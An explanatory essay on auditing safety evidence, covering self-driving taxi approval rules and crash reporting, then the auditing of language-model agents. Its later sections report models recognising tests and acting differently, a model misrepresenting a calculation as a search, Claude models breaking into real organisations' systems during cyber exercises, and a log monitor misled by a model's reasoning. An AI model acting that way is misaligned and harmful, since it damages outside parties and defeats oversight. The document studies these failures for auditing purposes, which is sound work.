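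One compromise is to count old miles at a discount. If the old version drove ten million miles without an event and the new one has driven one million, the upper bound on the new version's event rate depends on how much an old mile is worth:

| Value of an old mile | Equivalent miles | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 million | 3.0 |
| Half a new mile | 6 million | 0.5 |
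| A full new mile | 11 million | 0.27 |

Nobody can measure the discount in advance, and a single figure is too crude because an update may leave 99% of the taxi's behaviour unchanged and ruin the rest. After the August release, old evidence about school buses was worthless, though old evidence about braking for cut-ins may have been nearly as useful as before.

The choice is easier if the developer considers how much work it takes to repeat each kind of evidence. At ten seconds each, one computer can simulate 13,000 scenarios like those in Waymo's collision avoidance tests in about 36 hours, so the developer should rerun all of them, not only the ones that seem relevant. The developer should also compare the two versions run by run and examine every large change in behaviour, even when both versions pass. For example, a taxi that used to wait for a bus and now edges forward may still pass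 a collision test.

Track tests and road miles are expensive, so some evidence from them has to carry over from one release to the next. The developer should name the claims that rely on old evidence and explain why they still hold after the update. It can then check this by installing the release on part of the fleet first. Waymo's taxis drive about four million miles a week, so a tenth of them would cover a million miles in two and a half weeks. That is enough to notice if an event that normally happens ten times per million miles becomes twice as frequent, and the taxis still running the old version provide a comparison on the same streets in the same weather. This test is not enough for rare events, or for situations that hardly arise in those weeks, such as encounters with school buses in July.

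## Who checks the evidence and what the law requires

Countries differ in who decides whether the evidence for a new release is good enough. Under type approval, which the European Union uses, a public authority has to examine and approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the standards, and the regulator investigates problems afterwards. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) points out that the main risk of bad evidence therefore lies in the file of tests and inspections that the authority sees before sale under type approval, and in the reports that reach the regulator once the vehicles are on the road under self-certification. In June 2026, the EU and the United States both backed a common set of UN rules for automated driving.

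### Two UN texts with different legal force

On 24 June 2026, a UNECE forum voted twice on the same rules for self-driving cars, because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and includes the United States, Canada and China. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185 and approved it unanimously, and that 13 countries voted for GTR 26.

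As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month objection period. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day unless more than one fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object by 30 January 2027. A party that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation yet, is not bound by it. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which can't be right for Regulation 185.

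The June vote formally established GTR 26, but the regulation does not bind any manufacturer by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written reasons if it finds it cannot. Parties may also keep stricter rules. The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China is writing more detailed national rules based on the draft, according to a UNECE meeting record.

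Authorities may have to apply Regulation 185 before they have agreed guidance on what it means. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, at least a month after the regulation could enter into force.

### One taxi through the UN scheme

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers and their suppliers, sent NHTSA comments on the draft GTR in February 2026. Much of the public detail about how the taxi company would get approval under the new rules comes from these comments.

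The authority first audits the company's safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities for managing safety from development until the last taxi leaves service. An auditor might ask who has the power to stop a release, or how many near misses it takes before someone restricts the fleet. The draft requires periodic internal and external audits but does not specify how often, and the Alliance finds the qualifications for auditors unclear.

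Next, the company presents its tests, which must combine simulation, track driving and road driving. The authority assesses the test environments as well as the results. For the simulator, this includes a credibility assessment that even covers the qualifications of the people who run it.

The company then submits its safety case, which consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect each claim to the evidence. One claim might be that the taxi causes no foreseeable collision when a car cuts in. The argument would be that the simulated cut-ins represent those on the road and that the simulator's results match those from the track. The evidence would be the simulation results, the matched track runs and the traffic data. An auditor can challenge any of these. If the track runs were all in dry weather, for example, the evidence may be accurate, but the argument fails for rain.

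The draft requires someone independent to review the safety case, but the Alliance notes that it does not specify whether the reviewer has to come from outside the company. The authority also assesses the case and may order tests to confirm the company's results, but these tests are optional for each country. If authorities have the same choice under Regulation 185, a company could apply to the authority that tests least, because a taxi approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's requirements for an authority's competence also apply to countries that only accept approvals, and the British representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval.

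Once approved, the taxi must carry the data storage system described earlier. According to Sidley, the data must be retrievable through an electronic interface in standard formats, and the manufacturer must provide information on how to interpret the data. This should save investigators some of the work of decoding a proprietary file after a crash.

Finally, the company has to notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences in service, follow up serious events with short-term reports, and report broader trends periodically. The Alliance thinks the thresholds are too low. It argues that under the draft's "medical attention" test, a minor bump could become reportable because a passenger got a bandage from a pharmacy, and that counting tow-aways could include a taxi towed only because a sensor broke. It prefers the thresholds in the US reporting order, but that order also counts tow-aways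 of automated vehicles, so adopting it would not solve the second problem.

The scheme contains few numbers. For instance, the draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of scenarios. Two competent authorities could therefore disagree about whether the same safety case is sufficient. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

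### European approval and the AI Act

The European Union already has its own approval rules for automated driving systems, in the Commission's 2022 regulation. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that tests alone are not enough, and manufacturers also have to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime. Simulation alone is not enough either, so the authority has to conduct or witness physical tests.

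The manufacturer also needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its safety management system. A company that updates its fleet every week would issue about 150 releases in that time, so the certificate is evidence of how the company makes and checks changes, but little evidence of whether any particular release is safe.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, objected that, under the draft regulation, an authority might drive the car on public roads without meeting any situation that shows whether it anticipates danger. ETSC wanted specific track tests of anticipation before any road test. A criterion for caution near parked cars, such as the one discussed for the Santa Monica collision, would need such a track test. ETSC also wanted authorities, not manufacturers, to set acceptable levels of safety.

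The EU AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. Article 2 exempts AI systems covered by vehicle type approval from most of the Act, including its direct obligations for high-risk systems. The Act amends the vehicle laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components in vehicles. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An inspector can't cite the Act's logging article against the taxi today, though a later vehicle regulation may contain a similar duty. If the company used AI to choose which remote assistants to hire, that software would fall directly into the Act's high-risk category.

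### American self-certification and crash reports

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These standards cover features such as brakes and air bags and were written for vehicles with human drivers. A company can comply with all of them without showing any federal official how its software handles another vehicle cutting in front.

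Some states fill part of the gap. Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*, reviewed nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026, and sorted most of them into three groups:

| Group | What the company must do before driving | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Meet federal standards and traffic law, register and insure the vehicle | Georgia, North Carolina |
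| Self-certification | Also certify compliance through an official channel and submit a plan for dealing with the police | Arizona, Washington |
| Permit | Also obtain a permit from a public authority | California, Texas, Pennsylvania, District of Columbia |

The taxi could therefore start operating in Atlanta without a state review of its safety evidence, but in California it would need permits from two agencies, one for the vehicle and one for carrying passengers. Texas has also required a permit since September 2025 but sets few detailed conditions, while California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment.

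After release, companies must report crashes to NHTSA under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order covers crashes in which the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit, an air bag deploys or a vehicle is towed away. They must report other crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage, and some smaller ones, by the middle of the following month. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

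The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. It therefore doesn't cover near misses or faults such as driving past stopped school buses, although NHTSA can investigate these if it learns of them in other ways.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name or version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of what happened. Without the first two, an outside analyst can't check whether the software had changed or whether the vehicle was operating outside its ODD. Consumer Reports objects to these redactions in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

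Crash counts also mislead when the mileage is unknown. Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes in 20 million miles one year and 75 in 50 million miles the next. The count has nearly doubled, but the rate has fallen by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 per million miles. A rival with five crashes in one million miles would have the fewest crashes but the highest rate. Even a single company's counts are hard to compare over time, because earlier versions of the order also covered very slight contacts. NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the 2025 change in separate files.

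In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes a national strategy that also includes federal safety standards. Such standards would give NHTSA a criterion for driving behaviour, but under self-certification the manufacturer would still decide before release whether its vehicle meets them.

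### What independence requires

An auditor can be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to ask about each separately:

| Question | European type approval | US federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tests? | The regulation and the authority set some, and the manufacturer chooses most of the rest | The manufacturer |
| Who runs the simulator? | The manufacturer, but the authority assesses its credibility | The manufacturer |
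| Who sees the raw data? | The authority, if it asks for them | NHTSA, if it investigates |
| Who pays? | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer for its own tests, and the public for investigations |
| Who can refuse approval? | The authority | Nobody before sale, though NHTSA can order a recall afterwards |

The choice of tests probably matters more than who runs them. Suppose a developer has 1,000 cut-in scenarios and its taxi fails 50 of them. An auditor who picks 60 at random has only about a 4% chance of missing every failure. A developer who knows the results can easily pick 60 passes, and an official who watches all 60 can confirm that the results are genuine but can't tell whether they are typical.

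A company can reasonably run its own simulator, because an outsider might need months to learn it. But the auditor must be able to submit new scenarios, choose the random seeds and receive the complete output. For at least some runs, the auditor should also get the raw sensor data, since the company's summary may leave out the most important moment, as Cruise's crash report did.

Payment is harder to separate from the company, because the manufacturer is the obvious candidate to cover the cost. This becomes a problem when the manufacturer also chooses the laboratory, since a laboratory that fails the taxi may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. An authority could collect a fee from every applicant and assign the laboratory itself, so that the manufacturer still pays but no longer influences the choice.

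An audit protects people only if someone can act on a bad result. If the auditor finds that the simulator overestimates the taxi's braking, someone must be able to refuse approval, limit the taxi to lower speeds or demand more tests. UN Regulation 185 gives the approval authority this power. A country that adopts GTR 26 into a system of self-certification would have to decide whether to give it to anyone.

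### Self-attestation and the manufacturers' case

Consumer Reports fears that, under self-certification, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The company would write the criteria, choose the evidence, and conclude that its own argument is convincing. A 2,000-page document could then look more rigorous than a simple declaration even if no one outside the company had checked either. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself, require independent experts to do so, or achieve the same result another way. AAMVA, which represents American motor vehicle administrators, asks for advance approval and independent third-party review. NHTSA (2025) had proposed a programme for automated vehicles in January 2025 that included an independent assessment.

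The Alliance supports safety cases in principle, and it supported adoption of the GTR. Its objections concern who gets to review them and when.

A safety case reveals design choices, weaknesses and years of engineering work, and any reviewer who receives it could leak something to a competitor. In American courts, people who sue a company can also demand its internal documents. If an engineer writes "we are unsure how well this works in fog", a lawyer might later read that sentence to a jury, so companies would have a reason to write less candid safety cases. The Alliance asks for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions in court.

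These are good reasons to restrict publication, but not to keep out inspectors, who can work under the confidentiality agreements the Alliance asks for. Some legal protection for candid analysis might also lead to more honest safety cases. That protection should not cover the logs and test results, which an injured person may need to show what happened.

The burden of documentation and review matters most when software changes quickly. The Alliance warns that heavy documentation can freeze a design and slow improvements. It also says the draft sets no deadline for an authority's decision and provides no way to appeal. A slow review could also delay repairs such as Waymo's school bus fix. A workable rule would let companies install urgent fixes immediately and have the authority review them afterwards, but require advance approval for a new city, higher speeds or a redesigned driving system.

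The strongest objection is the Alliance's claim that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the GTR expects. The Alliance also doubts that there are enough qualified outside reviewers, and wants to allow internal reviewers if they are organisationally separate from the developers. It would prefer a system that relies on document reviews, audits and enforcement after release.

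If the Alliance is right about agencies' limited capacity, an approval may be weaker evidence of safety than it appears. But the shortage also weakens self-certification, because an agency that can't understand a safety case before release will struggle to investigate the same system after a crash. Internal reviewers could reasonably handle routine updates, where speed matters and they know the system best. Reviewers who don't depend on the company for a salary should handle first deployments, major expansions and responses to serious failures.

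### How ready the audit methods are

There are doubts about auditors' expertise as well as manufacturers'. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the association of the country's TÜV inspection companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute proposed a "certification readiness matrix". One axis lists the stages of an AI system's life, from planning and data collection to operation, and the other lists properties such as safety, security, robustness and explainability. Each cell is meant to show how ready auditors are to examine that property at that stage, so that people can track progress. The general verdict in 2022 was that many methods and tools for auditing AI were still research topics and not yet usable in practice.

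For automated vehicles, progress since then has been uneven:

| What an auditor examines | Change since 2022 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety management | Audits are now part of EU law and the UN texts | Agreed qualifications for auditors |
| The simulator | The EU credibility assessment and ISO/PAS 34506 give auditors a procedure | A general threshold for how accurate is accurate enough |
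| The safety case | The UN texts make it central to approval | Agreement on how many scenarios are sufficient |
| Operation | The UN texts require data storage and in-service reports | Routine methods for turning the data into a safety assessment |
| The neural network itself | ISO published a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in 2024 | A way to prove that the network will recognise every pedestrian |

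Most of the progress has been in procedures and documents. An authority can now check whether a company has a sound process for finding dangerous scenarios, but it has no accepted method for deciding when the company has found enough of them. The Alliance complains that the requirement to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations therefore creates an endless testing obligation. A company can also stop early and call the remaining scenarios unforeseeable. The UN working group has started to plan a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Until the group or a national authority settles the question, each reviewer will have to judge how many scenarios are enough.

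## Language-model agents and systems that recognise a test

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a terminal, a web browser or a database. Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its code and the internet and asks why a payment test keeps failing. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code for an hour with nobody watching. An auditor could apply the same six conditions to this agent as to the taxi, but several of them are harder to meet:

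| Condition | Taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Stay two metres clear | "Do not act outside the scope of the task" |
| Coverage | Roads, speeds and weather in the ODD | Any request, code or website the agent can reach |
| Accurate simulator | Brakes, sensors and other drivers | Users, files and the results of tool calls |
| Usable records | Sensor data, planned paths, commands | A text log of messages, tool calls and results |
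| Predictions that can fail | Breaches per million miles | Breaches per 100,000 responses |
| Independent check | Access to the simulator and logs | Access to the model and private conversations as well |

The agent has no bounded ODD, because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. The nearest equivalent is the set of tools, accounts and websites it may use, but this helps only if the restriction works. The criteria are also vaguer. If the agent fixes the payment test by changing a settings file that other teams share, one reviewer might consider that part of the task and another might consider it a breach. Vadlamani and colleagues note that much safety research still assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

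The agent is easier to audit than the taxi only in its records. Its log is mostly text, and the developer can load the same model at any point in the log and run the continuation a hundred times, whereas re-simulating the taxi's cut-in requires reconstructing the street in simulation.

### One model stages the test for another

Writing thousands of realistic tasks by hand would take too long, so developers have one language model stage them for another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two open-source tools for this in late 2025, called Petri and Bloom. An audit with Petri works roughly like this:

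1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. For instance, the coding agent has deleted a customer's data by mistake, and its manager asks for a progress report.
2. An auditor model writes the agent's instructions and invents the tools it can call.
3. The auditor plays the manager and makes up the result of every tool call. If the agent asks for a list of files, the auditor writes a plausible one.
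4. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it against written criteria, such as whether the agent deceived anyone.

In Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour, such as hiding mistakes, instead of a situation. The program then generates many situations in which that behaviour could occur, runs them and calculates how often the judge found it.

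Both tools run in closed loop. The auditor steers towards situations where the agent is likely to fail, like the simulated traffic that Feng and colleagues trained to cause crashes. But auditors can't weight these results to get a failure rate, because nobody knows how often a real manager would ask for a report just after the agent had deleted something.

The judge makes mistakes too. Suppose it catches 90% of bad responses but wrongly flags one good response in 10,000. If 10 responses in 100,000 are bad, it flags nine of them and about 10 good ones, so the measured rate is nearly twice the true one. If a new model triples the true rate to 30, the judge flags about 37, so the measured rate only roughly doubles. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it relied heavily on model judges and could not check all their verdicts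 by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates from a single judge.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested a method that does not depend on invented situations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real conversations with a model that is not yet public:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the model in service, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
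2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. For each known kind, a judge model with fixed instructions counts the bad responses. Their share is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge counts bad responses in real conversations with the new model.

The simulation stops before the user can react, so it resembles the taxi's open-loop tests. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

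The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error.

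| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Forecast and observed rates, 60 pairs across three releases | Correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale |
| Typical error | A factor of 1.5 (median) |
| Direction of change, where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | Right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts |
| GPT-5.4 rates, compared with estimates from the difficult prompts | Closer in 6 of 9 categories |
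| GPT-5.4 rates, compared with assuming no change from the previous model | Closer in 11 of 20 categories |

The last row is the most sobering, because assuming no change takes no work, and the replay was no more accurate on average over all 20 categories. The replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a result at least that good would occur 11% of the time by chance. A developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much. The same judge is used for the forecast and the later count, so its errors can make them agree more closely than the true rates do.

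The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to a software reality gap, meaning differences between the replay system and the one that serves real users. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer can look for such differences before release by replaying conversations with the model already in service and comparing the results with its known real rates.

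Like road testing, the method cannot measure rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay because the results of their tool calls depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original log, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some online services. A third model had to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, which is close to chance.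 This is good evidence of realism, but simulated and real continuations can look equally real and still differ in how often they contain a rare failure.

An auditor without access to OpenAI's logs could use the method with public data to make rough forecasts for chat. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The study did not test public data for agents.

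### When the system recognises the test

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The emission controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they described a mode in which the cars were hardly ever driven. Researchers discovered the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

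Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. The effect on the estimate is the same. Let *a* be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, *t* its failure rate in those runs and *s* its failure rate when it takes the situation for real. Then

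measured failure rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *s*.

Suppose the coding agent misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it classifies as real and 0.1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the misbehaviour rate measured in testing is 0.29%. If it mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, its misbehaviour rate in use is 1.9%, more than six times as high.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The share of runs in which GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people would check or grade it ranged from 0.8% to 76% across conventional tests, compared with 0.12% in real conversations.

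These figures do not measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Many of the tests had an easily recognised format, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested while it works. But the researchers found that reasoning about the test affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, than in replayed conversations.

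The most direct response to systems that recognise a test is to make the tests more realistic. The replay figures for chat are encouraging, but staged tests of agents are less realistic. Anthropic acknowledges that the human messages in its simulations, which a language model writes, can sound machine-written.

An auditor can also examine the model's internal states, and so doesn't have to rely on what the model writes. Anthropic used one program that translates patterns of activity inside the network into sentences, and another that measures how closely those patterns match particular words. In some cases the results weakly suggested that a model's statements were more confident than its internal state. But the translating program can invent explanations, so this evidence is still too uncertain to be the only basis for passing or failing a model.

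The remaining way to deal with systems that recognise a test is to measure their behaviour in use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. For an agent, this means searching the logs of its real work, although a model that can mistake a simulation for reality can also mistake real work for a simulation.

### Models that took real systems for simulated ones

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

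Four incidents occurred across seven runs of 10 to 34 hours each. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system but stopped when it recognised that its target was real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

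Anthropic had records of all four incidents, but its first search found only three. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts and led to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Staff found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in August, after they noticed more transcripts with internet access while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

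The logs recorded each step the models took, but the reasons for those steps were harder to establish. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation. In July Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and judged the incidents closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

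Reviewers showed each tool result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the log, and the copies interpreted 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only about 1% of its actions. This suggests that it could recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

The reviewers also used a form of counterfactual re-simulation. They edited the log just before a harmful step, let the model continue many times and counted how often it went ahead:

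| Model | Change to the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clear signs that the system is real | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | It never went ahead by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
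| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company is real | It continued in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It continued in 23% of runs, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | It never continued |

For Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than whether the target was real. This points to a fault in the criteria as well as in the model, because none of the original instructions said which systems were in scope. The reruns are limited because another model made up the tool results and each rerun started from a log that already contained hours of the original model's work.

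Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews logs after the fact, on the recorded incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. When the reviewers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. In contrast, the monitor flagged the internal research model's harmful behaviour only because that model had written about the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both models' behaviour. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

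Nothing in the tests before release had suggested misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in accepting that a task can't be done. The version without the exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, but now considers the choice a mistake.

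Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its tests. In 150 runs of one of them, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The difference between the two newer models could be due to chance. Both took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the situation was simulated, which this time was true. This reverses Volkswagen's pattern, because *t* is higher than *s* and the test may overstate the danger. The risk in use then depends on how often a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one, which the test does not measure.

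### What outside assessors could see and publish

Anthropic investigated its own models, so an auditor would want someone else to repeat the investigation. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and engaged METR to investigate all four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to other transcripts and to employees.

Both companies also let assessors work on their premises in late 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model shortly before release, and those tests reveal little about how the company uses models internally or whether its monitors cover all of that use.

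Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The terms differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
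| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Openness about limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depend on them | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

METR's staff have Anthropic equipment and can use the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The work at OpenAI is more narrowly defined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

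OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. A narrow scope limits an audit because an assessor who may examine only agreed topics can't pursue an unexpected finding outside them.

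All these groups are internal auditors by the definition in *AI auditing*, since they have agreements with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

Publication has been the main point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first report under Anthropic's arrangement, shows that a company can limit what evaluators publish even without a veto. The report examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share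 its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, unlike California's regulators when Cruise showed them its video, but they can't check METR's conclusions against the evidence.
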